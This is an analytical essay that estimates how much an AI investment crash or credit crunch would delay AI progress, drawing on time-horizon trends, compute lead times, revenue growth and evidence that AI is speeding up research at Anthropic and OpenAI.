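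Part of the acceleration may come from how time horizons are measured. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks lasting 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. A model that can do one can do most of the others, so raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The leading models' horizons rose through this range in 2023 and 2024. If that made horizons rise unusually fast, then with or without a crash, forecasts based on those years are too optimistic.

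Uncertainty about how long tasks take humans matters less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible error in those times could make an AI model's time horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Whitfill and colleagues' model uses only growth rates, so an error that affects every horizon equally hardly changes its results.

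AI does much worse on real research than on METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, an extrapolation of METR's scale gave the leading models a time horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026. OpenAI's own figure was about 12 minutes, 133 times shorter, and had been growing much more slowly than the extrapolation. Some of the gap may have other causes, since a company's real tasks can include some that nobody could complete. But a one-month horizon on METR's scale wouldn't mean that AI could replace a researcher for a month.

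### Why bigger projects take longer

Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho predicted in a 2025 article for Epoch AI that compute would grow more slowly even without a crash. They expected investors to pay for one expansion, see what the resulting models earned and only then pay for the next. Larger projects have longer lead times, so investors have to wait longer to see what the models earn.

| Investment in compute | What the developer has to do | Lead time |
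|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About 6 months |
| About $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Build a very large data centre and its power plant | 2–3 years |
| About $300 billion | Have a new chip factory built | 4–5 years |

Edelman and Ho estimate that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time for expansion. OpenAI had more than $15 billion of compute in 2025, and that amount was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this until about 2035. The increase is 67-fold, or less than two tenfold steps, so the last expansion would take only about two years longer than the first. The delays from successive expansions add up to five years.

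The predicted slowdown has not yet appeared. When Edelman and Ho wrote, the largest AI data centre they knew of drew about 300 megawatts. By November 2026, Amazon's site in New Carlisle had more than three times as much. The compute sold each quarter was still growing about 2.5-fold a year in mid-2026. Reaching $1 trillion by 2035 would require average growth of a little over 50% a year, and four large tech companies spent 84% more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before. These comparisons are early, because the predicted delay starts small, and they cover the whole industry, whereas the prediction was about one developer.

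Edelman and Ho's estimates of lead times have held up better. The large sites that Epoch AI tracked in 2025 took 1 to 3.6 years to reach their first gigawatt, close to the table's figures. But Edelman and Ho overestimated how cautious investors would be, at least for 2026. Tech companies committed trillions of dollars to future capacity without waiting for the previous round of investment to pay off.

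A credit crunch would probably make investors cautious again. Lenders who had lost money would want to see one data centre bring in rent before they financed another, and that would now take years instead of months. Lead times would also slow the recovery, because a developer that regained funding in 2029 might not open a large new site until 2031 or 2032.

Edelman and Ho mention several ways around the problem. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, developers can apply for permits before they have funding, and a determined government could pay for several stages at once. They also think the effect might be only half as large as they estimate. A developer can also increase its training compute faster than its total compute by giving training a bigger share of the total. Edelman and Ho expected this to keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another year or two.

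Moving existing chips from serving customers to training would be valuable in a crash, but a developer can do it only once. Raising the largest training runs from 2.5% of the world's AI compute to 10% would make them four times as large, which is roughly a year of normal growth. The developer would then need new chips to go further, and would have given up paying customers.

### Growth that companies have already paid for

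Long lead times also delay the damage from a crash. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, argued in a discussion on his blog that past investment had already "baked in" much of the coming growth in compute, so cuts might take a couple of years to have an effect. By then, further advances might have attracted new investment. Todd was replying to a participant who argued that AI was unusually sensitive to investment because its progress relies on ever more money and researchers. The participant contrasted this with Apple, which held over $250 billion in 2017 without finding a good use for it, so a loss of investors' money would hardly have slowed the iPhone. Todd agreed that a large and lasting fall in investment would slow AI a lot.

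This argument persuaded the other participant, who no longer thought it likely that lower investment would weaken models and that weaker models would in turn reduce investment. Revenue growth gives the argument some support. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. A company growing that fast could pay for more of its own compute by the end of a two-year slump.

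However, a delay only postpones the loss of compute. If developers start no new sites in 2027, few will open in 2029, even if investors regain their enthusiasm in early 2028. A crash would do little harm if it lasted only a few months, or if developers could catch up by building faster. Shortages of chips and power would also limit the harm, because the first cancellations would only shorten the queue for them.

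Chip purchases are also less certain than buildings, because companies order chips much later. A company that ran out of cash could finish a building and leave it half empty. Todd's estimate of a couple of years is therefore reasonable for a crash that stops only new sites, but too long for one that also stops chip purchases.

If lending collapsed at the start of 2027 and didn't recover, most American sites due that year would probably still open, because they were already under way by November 2026. Compute would keep growing through 2027 if the sites' owners could still afford servers. From 2028, sites that would have been funded in early 2027 would be missing. Training and testing a model takes months more, so the first models affected would be those due in late 2028 or 2029. If companies also stopped buying servers, models due in early 2028 might be weaker than planned.

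In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, the effect would then build up, with two years of compute growth at half the normal rate delaying progress by one year and four years delaying it by two. A slump as deep as the one in British railways after 1847 would slow progress far more, because the installed base would grow by only about 40% in four years, an increase that takes about four months at today's rate. If research compute grew no faster than the installed base, four years of the slump would eventually bring little more progress than four months do now.

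Todd also admitted that the argument had weakened since he first wrote about a crash. At that time, the tech giants' spending was much lower relative to their revenue and they funded less of it with debt, so a fall in share prices could have left investment almost unchanged. By 2026, lenders had much more influence over how much the companies invested.

### Whether AI can do the research without more compute

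Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their model rules out a software-only singularity. In that scenario, AI systems improve AI software, the better systems do more research, and progress keeps accelerating without new chips. If something like this were under way, a fall in investment might come too late to slow AI much.

AI already does a significant part of the research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate was based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have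 an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The strongest evidence that AI speeds up AI development comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

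METR's estimate of the speed-up is uncertain. It ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on the method, and fell to 1.4-fold when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders can't check why METR thinks AI is responsible. Still, the result surprised even specialists. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15- to 1.3-fold this year.

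Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much help Anthropic's researchers must be getting from AI. Overall progress comes from training compute and better algorithms. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments grow at their old rate, labour has to increase by the square of that figure, or four- to ninefold. The easiest discoveries also run out sooner, so Cotra estimated that labour would now have to increase perhaps tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report an increase of about twelvefold.

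Thomas Kwa had made a lower estimate in a July note for METR (2026), guessing that overall progress would double once researchers became about 3.5 times as productive. The difference between 3.5 and 10 matters in a crash because, if doubling progress takes ten times as much labour, labour is a poor substitute for compute, and a developer that lost access to new chips would need a huge amount of labour to keep up.

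Nor is it clear that labour caused most of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips for experiments. After allowing for this, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. The argument uses a formula from Greenblatt:

pace of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

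If labour and research compute both rise tenfold, software improves ten times as fast. If only labour rises tenfold, software improves about 3.5 times as fast (10^0.55). A credit crunch that froze research compute would therefore remove most of the gain from automation but leave a substantial part.

Whitfill and colleagues' model has a version that includes labour, which can be used to compare these cases over the long run. It gives labour about two-thirds of the weight in finding better algorithms and compute one-third, while training still depends on compute alone. With their estimates, the horizon's growth is proportional to 1.31 times the logarithmic growth of compute plus 0.64 times the logarithmic growth of labour. The table treats fourfold growth in compute and 1.6-fold growth in staff, OpenAI's recent rate, as normal.

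| Research compute, per year | Research labour, per year | Growth of time horizon, compared with normal |
|---|---|---|
| Grows fourfold | Grows 1.6-fold | 100% |
| Grows twofold | Grows 1.6-fold | 57% |
| Stays flat | Grows 1.6-fold | 14% |
| Stays flat | Grows tenfold | 69% |
| Grows twofold | Grows tenfold | 112% |

Adding labour to the model changes the result little if all the researchers are human. Halving the growth of compute then reduces progress by 43%, close to the 45% that Whitfill and colleagues calculate. But if AI multiplied research labour by ten every year, progress would continue at more than two-thirds of its normal pace with no additional compute, and slightly faster than normal if compute grew at half its usual rate.

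Tenfold growth every year is a generous assumption, because Cotra infers a tenfold increase in total so far, and that may not happen again. AI labour also needs chips and money. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some AI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day, which would come to almost $6 million per person over 250 working days. A developer short of cash would have to limit this spending, and running the agents on its own chips would leave fewer chips for experiments.

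If customers used less AI in a recession, developers could use the idle chips for research at little extra cost. Research compute might then rise even if total compute did not grow. This would work best for a company with plenty of cash and long contracts for chips it couldn't otherwise use, as Anthropic might have if its sales stopped growing.

The larger doubt is whether AI can do the parts of research that are hard to check. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed about 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), a broader update that METR published in November, added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, AI models had to design new tests for AI. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated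 Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Poor judgment about which ideas to test would slow research more if compute were scarce. A researcher with enough chips to test a hundred ideas can keep the three that work, but one with a tenth of the chips can test only ten and has to choose them well. OpenAI said in September that people still decided which ideas to pursue, and it expected overall progress to lag behind the growth in code and experiments because research has many possible bottlenecks. METR, however, saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. Anthropic removed the analysis behind that conclusion too, and its compute was still growing fast when METR studied it.

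### How long a delay forecasters expect

Forecasters have estimated the length of a possible delay more often than its probability. The forecasts by Whitfill and colleagues and by Edelman and Ho both date from 2025, before AI did much research. Both assume that investment keeps rising but compute grows more slowly, so neither includes a crash. The effects of a crash would depend on its depth and length, which nobody can yet estimate from AI's own history.

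Market prices come closest to giving a probability of an AI crash. The price of insurance on CoreWeave's debt implies a 60% chance that the company will default, but that can't be treated as the chance of a crash, since CoreWeave could fail while Google and Amazon kept building.

A forecaster has to combine a guess about the chance of a crash with an estimate of the delay it would cause. Someone who thought there was a 30% chance of a crash that would delay AI capability by two and a half years should expect an average delay of nine months. The likely outcomes are almost no delay or one much longer than nine months, so the average is a poor basis for planning.

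The timing of a crash could matter as much as its size. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolated Anthropic's figures and found that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. A crash that began in early 2027 and stopped only new sites would hardly have reduced the supply of chips by then. If Todd's extrapolation is right, developers would start to run short of chips for testing ideas when they had more AIs doing research than ever.
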